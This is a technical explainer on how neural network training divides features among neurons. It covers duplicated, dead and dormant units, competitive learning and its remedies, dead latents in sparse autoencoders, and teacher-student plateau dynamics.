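# How training divides features among the neurons of a network

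## Neurons, features and the ways a layer can divide its work

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. A neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps that lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The usual loss depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't specify which neuron does which part of the work. After training, some neurons respond to one recognizable property of the input, some respond to several, some duplicate each other and some do nothing.

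How well we can understand a network by inspecting its neurons one at a time depends on how features are divided among them, and the network's behaviour does not reveal that division. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so a hidden neuron's activity over all the pixels can be viewed as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting the ones they liked. For the other, the researchers kept the architecture, drew new random weights and trained them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method, which reduces the error in small steps using samples of the data) until the output matched. In the Picbreeder network, distinct neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the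 eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form a patchwork, and the skull's left-right symmetry appears only at the output layer. Changing one weight of the Picbreeder network can open the mouth, while changing a weight of the trained network garbles the picture.

The comparison is weak evidence about networks in general. It covers only three Picbreeder images, and human selection shaped those networks in a way that ordinary training does not. It does show that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden layers.

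How a network divides features among its neurons also affects how much it forgets when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, using the function y = |x|. Two neurons are enough to compute it, one active for positive x and one for negative x. If a single later weight multiplies their sum, that weight sets the slope on both sides. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on positive x only, towards a new slope and back, and measured the error on negative x. Networks built by hand to share the symmetry forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, though too large a jump in slope broke the hand-built ones as well.

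### One hidden layer and five outcomes

Most of the theory concerns a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Here x is the input vector, wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's input weights, aᵢ is its output weight and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

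A feature here is a property of the input, or a direction in input space, that the network can use for its task, though usage varies. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and concede that the notion remains elusive. The overlap between a neuron's weight vector w and a feature direction v is their inner product w·v divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

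Suppose a made-up layer has five ReLU neurons and an input with three coordinates. Each coordinate is a feature that is either absent (zero) or present (positive).

| Neuron | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | specialized for A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | specialized for A, so A is duplicated |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | shared by B and C |
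| 4 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | dormant |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | dead |

A specialized neuron has weights that line up with one feature, and a shared neuron carries several. A shared neuron is usually called polysemantic when its features seem unrelated, as with a neuron that responds to cats and to cars. A dormant neuron hardly affects the output because its weights are close to zero, but they can still grow. A dead neuron has sizeable weights, but its weighted sum is negative or zero on every input, so the ReLU always outputs zero.

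A neuron that carries many features is different from a feature spread over many neurons, though people often confuse the two. In the table, a shared neuron is a row with several large entries, and a duplicated feature is a column with several. Either can occur without the other, or both can occur together. Suppose feature A drives two linear neurons by (0.71, 0.71) and feature B drives them by (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons are then shared and both features duplicated, even though there are as many neurons as features and the two patterns are orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations of this kind to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions.

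### How one neuron affects another's learning

Write r(x) = y(x) − f(x) for the residual, the part of the target y that the output does not yet match, and let the loss be the average of ½r(x)² over the data. A small change in aᵢ changes the output by σ(wᵢ·x) per unit, and a small change in wᵢ changes it by aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x. Gradient descent with very small steps (gradient flow) therefore moves the weights of neuron i at the rates

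daᵢ/dt = average of r(x) σ(wᵢ·x)

dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ × average of r(x) σ′(wᵢ·x) x

The right-hand sides contain only the neuron's own weights, the data and r, so the other neurons enter only through r, as Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025). The two formulas also explain how dead neurons differ from dormant ones. For a dead ReLU neuron, both σ and σ′ are zero on all the data, so both rates are zero whatever the residual is. For a dormant neuron, the rates are tiny because aᵢ and wᵢ are tiny, and they increase as the weights grow.

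The smallest possible case has two ReLU neurons, a single input x = 1 and a target y = 1. Neuron 1 starts with both of its weights at 0.2 and neuron 2 with both at 0.02. A neuron contributes aᵢwᵢ to the output, so the contributions start at 0.04 and 0.0004. Each neuron's two weights stay equal to each other, and each contribution grows at the rate 2r times its current size. The equations have an exact solution:

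| Time | Neuron 1 contributes | Neuron 2 contributes | Residual | Neuron 2, if trained alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.0023 | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.0069 | 0.303 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.0094 | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0098 | 0.008 | 0.544 |
| 6 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.985 |

Neuron 2 would have fitted the target by time 6 if it had been alone. Next to a neuron with a head start, it stalls at about one per cent of the output, because the other neuron eliminates the residual before neuron 2 can grow. Better initial alignment with the feature gives a neuron a similar advantage to larger initial size. If both neurons had started at 0.2, each would have finished at 0.5, and the layer would have represented the same feature twice. If the target had a second feature, some residual would remain, and neuron 2 could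 grow to fit it, provided that its weights respond to that feature.

*The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) describes how hidden units can crowd onto the same part of a task. The units cannot communicate, and each receives only its inputs and the error signal. Suppose a task has two parts, A and B, and A produces the larger error. All the units then tend to move towards A. Once they have solved A redundantly, only B's error remains, so they all start moving towards B, and the error on A returns. Fahlman and Lebiere called this the herd effect. The units usually divide between the two parts eventually, but this can take a long time.

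Their remedy was to train one unit at a time to correlate with the network's remaining error, then freeze that unit's input weights. Learning a benchmark with two interlocking spirals took 1,700 passes through the data on average with this method, compared with 8,000 for the best earlier network with the same optimizer. The two networks were also wired differently, so the speed-up is only indirect evidence for the herd effect.

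### Breaking the tie

In the example, the outcome depended on the starting weights, and in a standard layer it must depend on them or something similar. Swapping two neurons, along with their input and output weights, only changes the order of the terms summed in f(x), a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of r distinct neurons has r! equivalent orderings (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*), or more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. So neuron 7 in one training run has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another.

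If two neurons start out identical, their gradient updates will always be identical too. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) warned of this problem in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that popularized gradient training for networks with hidden layers. They noted that a system with equal starting weights can never learn a solution that needs unequal weights. They started from small random weights instead, which is still standard practice.

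Şimşek and colleagues proved the converse as well: under gradient flow, neurons that start out different never become identical in finite time, though they may approach each other without limit. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, extended the result to finite steps and to common optimizers such as SGD and Adam. If d is the distance between the weights of two neurons before a step and d′ the distance after it, then

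(1 − ηK) d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK) d

where η is the learning rate (the step size) and K bounds how fast the update changes as the weights change. When η is below 1/K the left side is positive and neurons cannot merge. Above it they can. The right side holds at any learning rate, so two neurons that have merged never separate again.

A network's design can also prevent its neurons from being interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks that do this by fixing some weights at random values, in different positions for each neuron.

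### What narrows the choice

Reordering neurons is the mildest of the changes that preserve a network's function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list others for ReLU networks. One can multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weight by the same number, duplicate a neuron and halve the output weights of both copies, or add a neuron with output weight zero. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) also describes adding groups of new neurons that have the same input weights and whose outputs cancel. To show how much hidden activity can vary, Braun and colleagues took a network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activity to look like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

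Ordinary training does not produce arbitrary hidden layers, so something must favour some over others. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that small weights and robustness to noise in the weights have this effect, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. Even the conditions that have this effect fix only how similar different inputs are to each other in the hidden layer. Rotating the whole layer preserves those similarities but changes what every neuron does. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately removes most of this freedom to rotate, which is the main reason to expect individual neurons to mean anything.

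Four ingredients of training recur in the cases that follow:

- Weight decay is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.
- An L1 penalty is a penalty on the sum of absolute values. It subtracts the same amount from large and small weights, so it favours a few large entries over many small ones.
- Gradient noise comes from computing each step on a random sample of the data instead of all of it.
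- Dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step.

Weight decay and an L1 penalty affect the division differently. In the two-neuron example, weight decay of strength λ on all the weights replaces the growth factor r by r − λ for both neurons, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 and the faint copy survives. An L1 penalty removes the copy. Once neuron 1 has settled, its gain r·w₁ equals the loss λ. Neuron 2 is smaller, so its gain r·w₂ is less than λ and it shrinks to zero. In larger networks, weight decay may even encourage copies. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) argues that permutation symmetry draws neurons towards each other under weight decay, and predicts blocks of near-identical neurons.

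Sampling noise cannot separate identical neurons, because both receive the same sample, but dropout can, because it may switch off one and not the other. Dropout also encourages the network to represent the same feature in more than one neuron, and Bereska and Gavves list this redundancy among the possible causes of polysemantic neurons.

### Measuring what a neuron does

Three common ways to establish a neuron's role are to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, to compare its weights with a feature direction, and to switch it off (ablate it) and see what changes. These methods give different results even in the two-neuron network. Both neurons respond to the same input and have an overlap of 1 with the feature, so they are equally specialized by activations and weights. However, switching off neuron 1 destroys the output, while switching off neuron 2 reduces it by one per cent.

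A neuron's weights can also favour one feature when most of its activation comes from others. Neuron 2 in the table of five has an overlap of 0.98 with feature A, and the inputs that activate it most will all contain A. But if A occurs alone in one input out of a hundred and B or C occurs alone in the rest, all at strength 1, A accounts for only 39 per cent of the neuron's total squared activation. The neuron is specialized but not monosemantic, since a monosemantic neuron is active almost only when one feature is present. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores specialization from the weights and monosemanticity from the share of squared activation that comes from the neuron's own cluster of inputs.

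A single overlap score can also hide structure within a neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of individual language-model neurons into several channels, each tied to its own set of words. Removing one output channel cut the neuron's promotion of that channel's words by 87 to 90 per cent and left its other functions largely intact.

The result of ablating a neuron depends on what replaces its activity. Zero is the usual choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is arbitrary. If a neuron's activity always stays near 5, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers rely on, while setting it to its average removes only the variation. Duplicated features cause a worse problem. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found six neurons that together help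 a language model choose a word that fits after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed all six.

In a trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing the neurons most selective for one class of image hurt accuracy less than removing neurons at random. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) likewise reports that most neurons have little effect when removed, and that selectivity is a poor guide to which ones do. Researchers still dispute how readable the neurons of large models are, partly because they disagree about which measures to trust, such as selectivity or the effect of removing a neuron.

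*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out a further limit of ablation. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that trained with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity during training. The networks learned their task without it, and in some cases they did better.

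## Competitive learning layers and the problem of dead units

In the layers described so far, neurons influence each other only through the shared residual. In competitive learning, they compete directly for each input instead. The neuron with the strongest response changes its weights, and the others keep theirs. The layer has no target output and just sorts its inputs into groups. This makes it a good first case, because one line of algebra determines which neuron learns what.

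David Rumelhart and David Zipser studied a deliberately simple version of competitive learning in a 1985 paper, which also appears as a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986).

1. The units of a layer form separate clusters. All units in a cluster receive the same input lines, each of which is on (1) or off (0).
2. Each unit starts with random positive weights that add up to 1.
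3. When an input arrives, each unit adds up its weights on the active lines. The unit with the largest sum wins and outputs 1, and the rest of its cluster outputs 0.
4. The winner gives up a fraction g of every weight and spreads the total evenly over the active lines. The losers don't change.

For a winning unit j, the change in the weight from line i is

Δwᵢⱼ = g (cᵢ/n − wᵢⱼ)

where cᵢ is 1 if line i is active and 0 if not, and n is the number of active lines. The changes add up to zero, so the unit's total weight stays at 1.

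The fixed total matters because, without a limit on the weights, one class can capture every pattern. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had run into this problem with an unsupervised rule for two classes. Whichever class started with more patterns received more reinforcement, and eventually it captured them all. Rosenblatt solved this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase.

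Under Rumelhart and Zipser's rule, a unit's weights stop changing on average when they equal the average of cᵢ/n over the inputs that the unit wins. If every input has the same number n of active lines, this means

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) × the probability that line i is active, given that unit j wins

Each unit's weights end up as an average of the inputs it wins. But the weights also determine which inputs it wins, so a layer usually has many equilibria. The starting weights and the order of the inputs determine which one the layer reaches. Some equilibria last longer than others. Rumelhart and Zipser measured stability by the average margin between the winner's response and those of the other units, and expected a layer to spend most of its time in equilibria where this margin is large.

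### What the units learned

Their first experiments used a 4 × 4 grid of input lines. Each input was a "dipole", two neighbouring points switched on together, which gives 24 possible inputs. The units had no information about the grid except which lines were active together. A cluster of two units nevertheless divided the grid into two compact halves within 400 presentations. The boundary was usually horizontal or vertical and occasionally diagonal. With four units, three came to respond to compact squares and the fourth to two unconnected patches.

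Rumelhart and Zipser derived the most stable division for dipoles. Let Nᵢ be the number of inputs that unit i wins, and Bᵢ the number of cases in which it wins an input but loses an overlapping one. The most stable state minimizes the sum of Bᵢ/Nᵢ. For two units, B₁ = B₂ = B, and the sum becomes BN/(N₁N₂), where N is the total number of inputs. This is smallest when the border is short and the two shares are equal. The theory predicts the shape of the division but not which unit gets which half.

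The next inputs were pairs of letters drawn on a 7 × 14 grid. When the pairs were AA, AB, BA and BB, two units learned to detect the letter in one position, which was the first in some runs and the second in others. Four units learned to detect the four whole pairs. When the first letter was A or B and the second was A, B, C or D, two units always divided the inputs by the first letter, and four units always divided them by the second.

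Similarity here depends only on the number of shared active lines. With single letters, two units grouped A with E and B with S, pairs that overlap in the font used. Rumelhart and Zipser then overrode this grouping by adding a second letter, training on AA, BA, SB and EB. The units now grouped A with B, and continued to do so when the second letter was absent.

Horizontal and vertical lines were harder to separate. On a 6 × 6 grid, each horizontal line crosses every vertical line but shares no point with another horizontal one. In a cluster of two units, each unit therefore tended to win three lines of each kind, which loses the distinction the researchers wanted. They added a second grid that showed the same horizontal line whenever the first grid showed any horizontal line, and the same vertical line whenever it showed any vertical one. Two units learned to respond to this extra grid, but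 without it their responses were no better than chance, because the unit that had won all six vertical lines had equal weights on all 36 points of the original grid, and so did the other unit.

Four units did better: two of them took three vertical lines each, and the other two took three horizontal lines each. They kept this division after the extra grid was removed, because a vertical line covers six of the points where its own unit has weight, but only three of the points where a unit with three horizontal lines does. A further layer of two units, fed by two such clusters, then learned to separate horizontal from vertical lines. A usable feature therefore depended on having more units than categories, and on all of those units taking part.

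### A unit that never wins

Some units in a competitive layer may never learn. When the inputs are letters on a grid, much of the grid stays empty, and a unit may start with most of its weight on input lines that no letter activates. That unit never wins, and because only winners learn, its weights never change.

The problem of dead units is easiest to see in a version of the algorithm that much later work used. The unit whose weight vector w is nearest to the input x wins, and its weight vector moves a fraction g of the way toward x: Δw = g(x − w). When all inputs and weight vectors have the same length, the nearest unit is also the one that responds most strongly.

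Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 8 and 9, all equally frequent, and three units, P, Q and R, start at 3, 7 and 20. P wins 1 and 2 and settles around 1.5. Q wins 8 and 9 and settles around 8.5. R wins no inputs, so it stays at 20.

More training can't make R win. A winner always moves to a point between its old position and the input, so P stays between 1 and 3 and Q between 7 and 9. Every input is therefore within 2 of P or Q and at least 11 from R. Changing the learning rate makes no difference, as long as the winner doesn't overshoot the input. If R had started at 10, it would have won the 9s immediately. Q would have moved to 8, and the average squared distance between inputs and winners would have ended at 0.125 instead of 0.25.

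Unlike a dead ReLU neuron, R would learn normally if P and Q were not there. Its position matters only relative to theirs, so most remedies change how the units compete rather than the unit itself.

### Bringing every unit into use

Rumelhart and Zipser proposed two remedies. In leaky learning, the losers also move towards each input, but at a much lower rate (ten times lower in their experiments). With rates of 0.01 for the winner and 0.001 for the losers, R drifts towards 5, the mean of all the inputs, and wins its first input, a 9, after about 1,100 presentations. The leak also shifts units that were already winning inputs. Q now settles near 7.9 instead of 8.5, because it moves slightly towards 1 and 2 whenever P wins. DeSieno objected in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988) that leaky learning distorts the final regions towards the average of all the inputs.

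The other remedy makes a unit more sensitive every time it loses and less sensitive every time it wins. In terms of distance, each unit has a circle around it that grows with losses and shrinks with wins, and the contest compares distances to the circles. R wins a 9 once its circle's radius exceeds Q's by 10.5. Rumelhart and Zipser found that both methods gave similar results, but thought the second was harder to analyse and more likely to distort the learning.

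DeSieno turned this idea into a rule with an explicit target. The layer keeps a running estimate pᵢ of how often unit i is the nearest, and computes a bias

bᵢ = C (1/N − pᵢ)

where N is the number of units. The unit with the smallest squared distance minus bias then gets to learn. DeSieno called this a conscience, since a frequent winner holds back. In the main test, 15 units all started at 0.5 and the inputs were products of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so most were close to zero. With the conscience, the units divided the inputs into nearly equal shares after 3,200 steps. Without it, they had not managed this after 32,000. When DeSieno left a gap in the inputs between 0.2 and 0.4, only one ordinary unit got across, and it then won everything on the far side.

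The constant C sets how far away a unit can be and still be rescued. DeSieno used C = 10, which is large for inputs between 0 and 1. It would be too small to rescue R in the example with P, Q and R, because R has to make up a squared distance of about 121, which takes a C of more than 241. But with a C that large, Q starts winning inputs from the wrong group once R has joined. P is then nearest to half the inputs and Q to a quarter, so their biases differ by about 60, which is more than the squared distance of 36 from Q, now at 8, to the input 2.

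Frequency-sensitive competition does not require choosing C, because it multiplies each unit's distance by the unit's number of wins. If the counts start at one and the learning rate is 0.01, R first wins after Q has won about six times, and then moves slowly inwards. In *Multiple Stage Vector Quantization Using Competitive Learning*, Watkins and Tummala describe the resulting use of the units as remarkably even. They also describe the method as faster than a conscience because it calculates the distances only once per input.

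Teuvo Kohonen's feature maps arrange the units in a row or on a grid and let the winner's neighbours learn too. The textbook by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer gives the rule as

Δwᵢ = η Λ(i, i*) (x − wᵢ), with Λ(i, i*) = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where η is the learning rate, i* is the winner and d is the distance between the two units in the row or grid, not between their weights. If R sits next to Q in the row and σ is 1, R moves at 61 per cent of Q's rate whenever Q wins, however far away its weights are. The width σ shrinks during training, so that units can specialize later on. Use doesn't become equal, though. In one dimension, the density of units grows only as the ⅔ power of the density of inputs: a region with eight times as many inputs gets four times as many units, each of which wins twice as often.

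Neural gas, which Martinetz and Schulten introduced in 1991, does not use a grid. It ranks the units by their distance to the input and multiplies each unit's step by exp(−k/λ), where k is 0 for the nearest unit, 1 for the next and so on. R ranks last for every input, but with λ = 1 it still moves at 14 per cent of the winner's rate. Here too, the influence on the losers shrinks over time.

A more principled way to let losers learn comes from statistics. Nowlan, in *Maximum Likelihood Competitive Learning*, treats each unit as the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the layer as a mixture of them. Every unit then moves in proportion to the probability that it generated the input:

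p(j | x) = exp(−|x − wⱼ|²/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−|x − wₖ|²/2σ²)

Winner-take-all learning approximates this by giving all the responsibility to the most probable unit. Nowlan trained a linear classifier on top of both versions. For handwritten digits, soft competition raised test accuracy from 87.6 to 91.8 per cent with 40 units, and from 90.1 to 94.0 per cent with 150. Nowlan measured accuracy and not the number of units in use, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from rescued units. Soft competition doesn't always rescue a dead unit. R's share of responsibility for a 9 is about 6 per cent with σ = 5, but with σ = 1 it is below 10⁻²⁶, which leaves R effectively dead.

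### Equal use and different features

A layer can use all its units equally and still waste some of them. If two units with identical weights take turns winning, a conscience mechanism won't correct the duplication, because it only evens out how often units win. Whole clusters can also duplicate each other. Rumelhart and Zipser hoped that separate clusters would find different features, but conceded in a footnote that this isn't certain.

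In *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (1990), Mozer equalizes the use of units by adding an error term that penalizes them for winning more or less than their share, then gradually turning it off. He uses a separate method to obtain different features, subtracting the winner's weight vector from the input and passing only the remainder to the next cluster. Suppose the inputs are the four corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±0.5), and each cluster has two units. The first cluster learns to separate left from right, with weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Only (0, ±0.5) remains after subtraction, so the second cluster has to separate up from down. Cascade-correlation uses the remaining error in a similar way.

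Mozer compressed an image with up to 80 such clusters and retained more of the signal than an earlier autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) at all three compression levels compared. Watkins and Tummala combined subtraction with frequency-sensitive competition. Their two stages of eight units each gave a mean squared error of 63.7 on a test image, compared with 71.0 for a single layer at the same number of bits per pixel, and needed 9 training passes instead of 16. The two set-ups also used different block sizes to divide the image, so subtraction may not account for the whole difference.

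Subtraction works between clusters. To make units within a single layer differ, Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, dropped the rule that only one can be active. Each unit has an output yᵢ and a threshold tᵢ, and units inhibit each other through lateral weights uᵢⱼ, which are zero or negative. Besides the input weights, two things change:

Δuᵢⱼ = −α (yᵢyⱼ − p²)

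Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p)

The threshold rule keeps every unit in use by making a silent unit more sensitive until it is active for a fraction p of the inputs. The lateral rule pushes units to respond differently, since the inhibition between two units stops changing only when they are active together as often as chance predicts. If p is 0.1, two duplicate units are active together ten times as often as chance predicts, so the inhibition between them grows until their responses differ. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) note that many later sparse coding networks use the same kind of inhibition.

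Inhibiting outputs can still fail when one feature is part of another. Take the patterns ab and abc, and give each unit a total weight of 1. The unit for ab has weights of ½ and the unit for abc has weights of ⅓, so both respond to abc with 1 and tie. In *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning*, Spratling and Johnson (2002) let units compete for inputs instead, with each active unit blocking its preferred inputs from reaching the others. In all 25 runs, six units trained on six overlapping patterns each learned a different pattern. When the layer was shown abcd, which was not in the training set, its units for ab and cd responded.

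### Unused codes and dead latents

Winner-take-all learning returned as a component of deep networks. In the vector-quantized autoencoder of Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017, *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*), an encoder network turns an image or a sound into vectors, and the layer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list of learned codes. Only the chosen code moves towards the vector, so codes can die just as R did. A code that used to win can also die because the encoder keeps training, and its outputs can move away from that code. When most codes go unused, researchers call it codebook collapse. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) fixed this in their music generator, *Jukebox*, by moving any code whose use fell below a threshold onto a randomly chosen encoder output. In the example, this would mean moving R onto one of the inputs.

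Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for readable features inside language models, also develop dead units. They reconstruct a model's internal activity using a very wide hidden layer of units called latents, only a few of which may be active at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Unlike a random restart, this directs the latents at the remaining error. Dead latents become more common as autoencoders get larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on ten million tokens (pieces of text), and found about 2 per cent dead in an autoencoder with one million latents, 35 per cent with four million and 65 per cent with 34 million.

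Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made the competition explicit by keeping only the k largest activations for each input. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents died. Two changes reduced this to 7 per cent in an autoencoder with 16 million latents. One was to initialise each latent's input weights in the same direction as its output weights. The other was an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the residual left by the live ones. Like leaky learning, this loss gives a gradient to latents that lose the competition, but it moves them towards the residual instead of the average input.

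## Student networks that learn from a teacher network

For most data, nobody can list the features that a layer should find, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron has found the right one. Physicists who study learning avoid this problem by generating the data with a second network, the teacher. They fix the teacher's weights, feed it random inputs and record its outputs. The network under study, the student, has the same design but starts from random weights and trains on the teacher's inputs and outputs. The teacher's neurons therefore define the right features, and researchers can check which student neuron matches which teacher neuron.

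The student has K hidden neurons with input weights wᵢ, and the teacher has M hidden neurons with input weights vₙ. Most of the theory uses a simplified network, the soft committee machine, in which every output weight equals 1. The output is then the sum of the neurons' activities, and only the input weights change during training. The N coordinates of each input are independent Gaussian random numbers, and every training step uses a new input. The classic choice of activation function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

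### From thousands of weights to a few overlaps

In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, replaced the individual weights with two sets of inner products:

Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ, between student neuron i and teacher neuron n

Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, between student neurons i and j

Their teacher vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so dividing Rᵢₙ by the student neuron's length, √Qᵢᵢ, gives the normalized overlap used so far.

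R and Q are enough because the inputs are Gaussian. This makes the weighted sums wᵢ·x and vₙ·x jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by R, Q and the fixed inner products among the teacher's vectors. Every average over the inputs, including the error, depends only on these numbers. With 1,000 inputs and K = M = 3, the 3,000 student weights reduce to nine values of R and six of Q.

Let t be the number of examples so far divided by N, and r(x) the residual, as before. For large N, the overlaps follow the equations

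dRᵢₙ/dt = η × average of r(x) σ′(wᵢ·x) (vₙ·x)

dQᵢⱼ/dt = η × average of r(x) [σ′(wᵢ·x) (wⱼ·x) + σ′(wⱼ·x) (wᵢ·x)] + η² × average of r(x)² σ′(wᵢ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x)

The η² term comes from the randomness of single examples and becomes negligible at small learning rates. Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* derived all the averages in closed form for sigmoidal neurons, so a computer can solve the equations quickly even for large K and M. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) later proved that, over any fixed stretch of t, the overlaps in real training differ from the equations' solution by at most a constant divided by √N.

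### The plateau

Saad and Solla's main example has three student neurons, three teacher neurons and a learning rate of 0.1. The student neurons start with different lengths and almost no overlap with the teacher. They soon become nearly identical, and every student neuron overlaps equally with every teacher neuron. The error then stays almost constant for a long time. After this plateau, each student neuron aligns with a different teacher neuron and the error falls to zero.

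The neurons become alike because a sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero. The linear part of the teacher's output depends only on the sum v₁ + v₂ + v₃, so at first every student neuron can reduce the error by turning towards that sum. At the plateau, for K = M and a small learning rate,

Qᵢⱼ = 1/(2K − 1) for all i and j, and Rᵢₙ = 1/√(K(2K − 1)) for all i and n

For K = 3 this gives Q = 0.2 and R = 0.26, a normalized overlap of 0.58 with each teacher neuron. In the terms used earlier, every feature is duplicated in all the neurons, so every neuron is shared by all the features. The error is only 0.0203, which is 96 per cent below the 0.5 of a network that always outputs zero, even though none of the student's neurons has specialized yet.

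The symmetric state is unstable. If student neuron 1 overlaps slightly more with teacher neuron 1 than with the others, it correlates better with the part of the residual that teacher neuron 1 causes, and the difference grows. Saad and Solla linearized the equations around the plateau and found that the difference grows exponentially. It increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) whenever ηt advances by

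τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

which is roughly 2πK for large K. For K = 3 and η = 0.1, that takes about 217N examples. Each time the initial differences are ten times smaller, the plateau therefore lasts about 500N examples longer. To first order, the growing differences don't change the error at all, so the loss curve stays flat while the neurons are already separating.

The differences among the initial overlaps, however small, decide which student neuron learns which feature. For very large N, one could predict the matching by solving the equations. In networks of realistic size, the random examples can also affect the outcome. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated how large N must be for the theory to predict the error within 10 per cent. With two student neurons and one teacher neuron, N had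 to be about 2,000 times as large for a nearly symmetric start that led to a plateau as for a less symmetric start that did not.

When the teacher's neurons are equally important, all the student neurons specialize at about the same time. Saad and Solla found that with a graded teacher, whose neurons differ in importance, specialization happens in sequence, starting with the most important teacher neuron. Small initial weights can also produce a series of plateaus, through a different mechanism.

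If the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, each student neuron still learns mainly one teacher neuron but also learns a little of every teacher neuron left over, so the leftover features are spread thinly over the whole layer. For ten student neurons and twelve teacher neurons, Saad and Solla's approximate formulas give each student neuron a final R of 0.98 for its own teacher neuron, 0.1 for each of the two that no student neuron has matched, and 0.001 for each of those that other student neurons have matched.

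### What lengthens or shortens the plateau

A higher learning rate shortens the plateau, up to the point where training no longer converges. Weight decay lengthens the plateau. Saad and Solla showed in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks* that it slows the growth of the differences between neurons, and that above a certain strength it stops this growth completely. The symmetric state is then stable, and the student never leaves it. They found no case in which moderate decay improved or sped up learning, and suggested that this is typical of training in which every example is new. A little noise in the teacher's output shortens the plateau, but a lot of noise lengthens it.

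Similar features are harder to separate. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada varied the angle between two teacher vectors and found that the length of the plateau grows roughly as the inverse cube of that angle, so halving the angle makes the plateau about eight times longer. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the output, avoided the plateau almost entirely. Near the symmetric state, pulling two neurons apart hardly changes the output, so the method takes much larger steps in that direction. However, it requires inverting a large matrix, and this calculation becomes unstable where neurons coincide.

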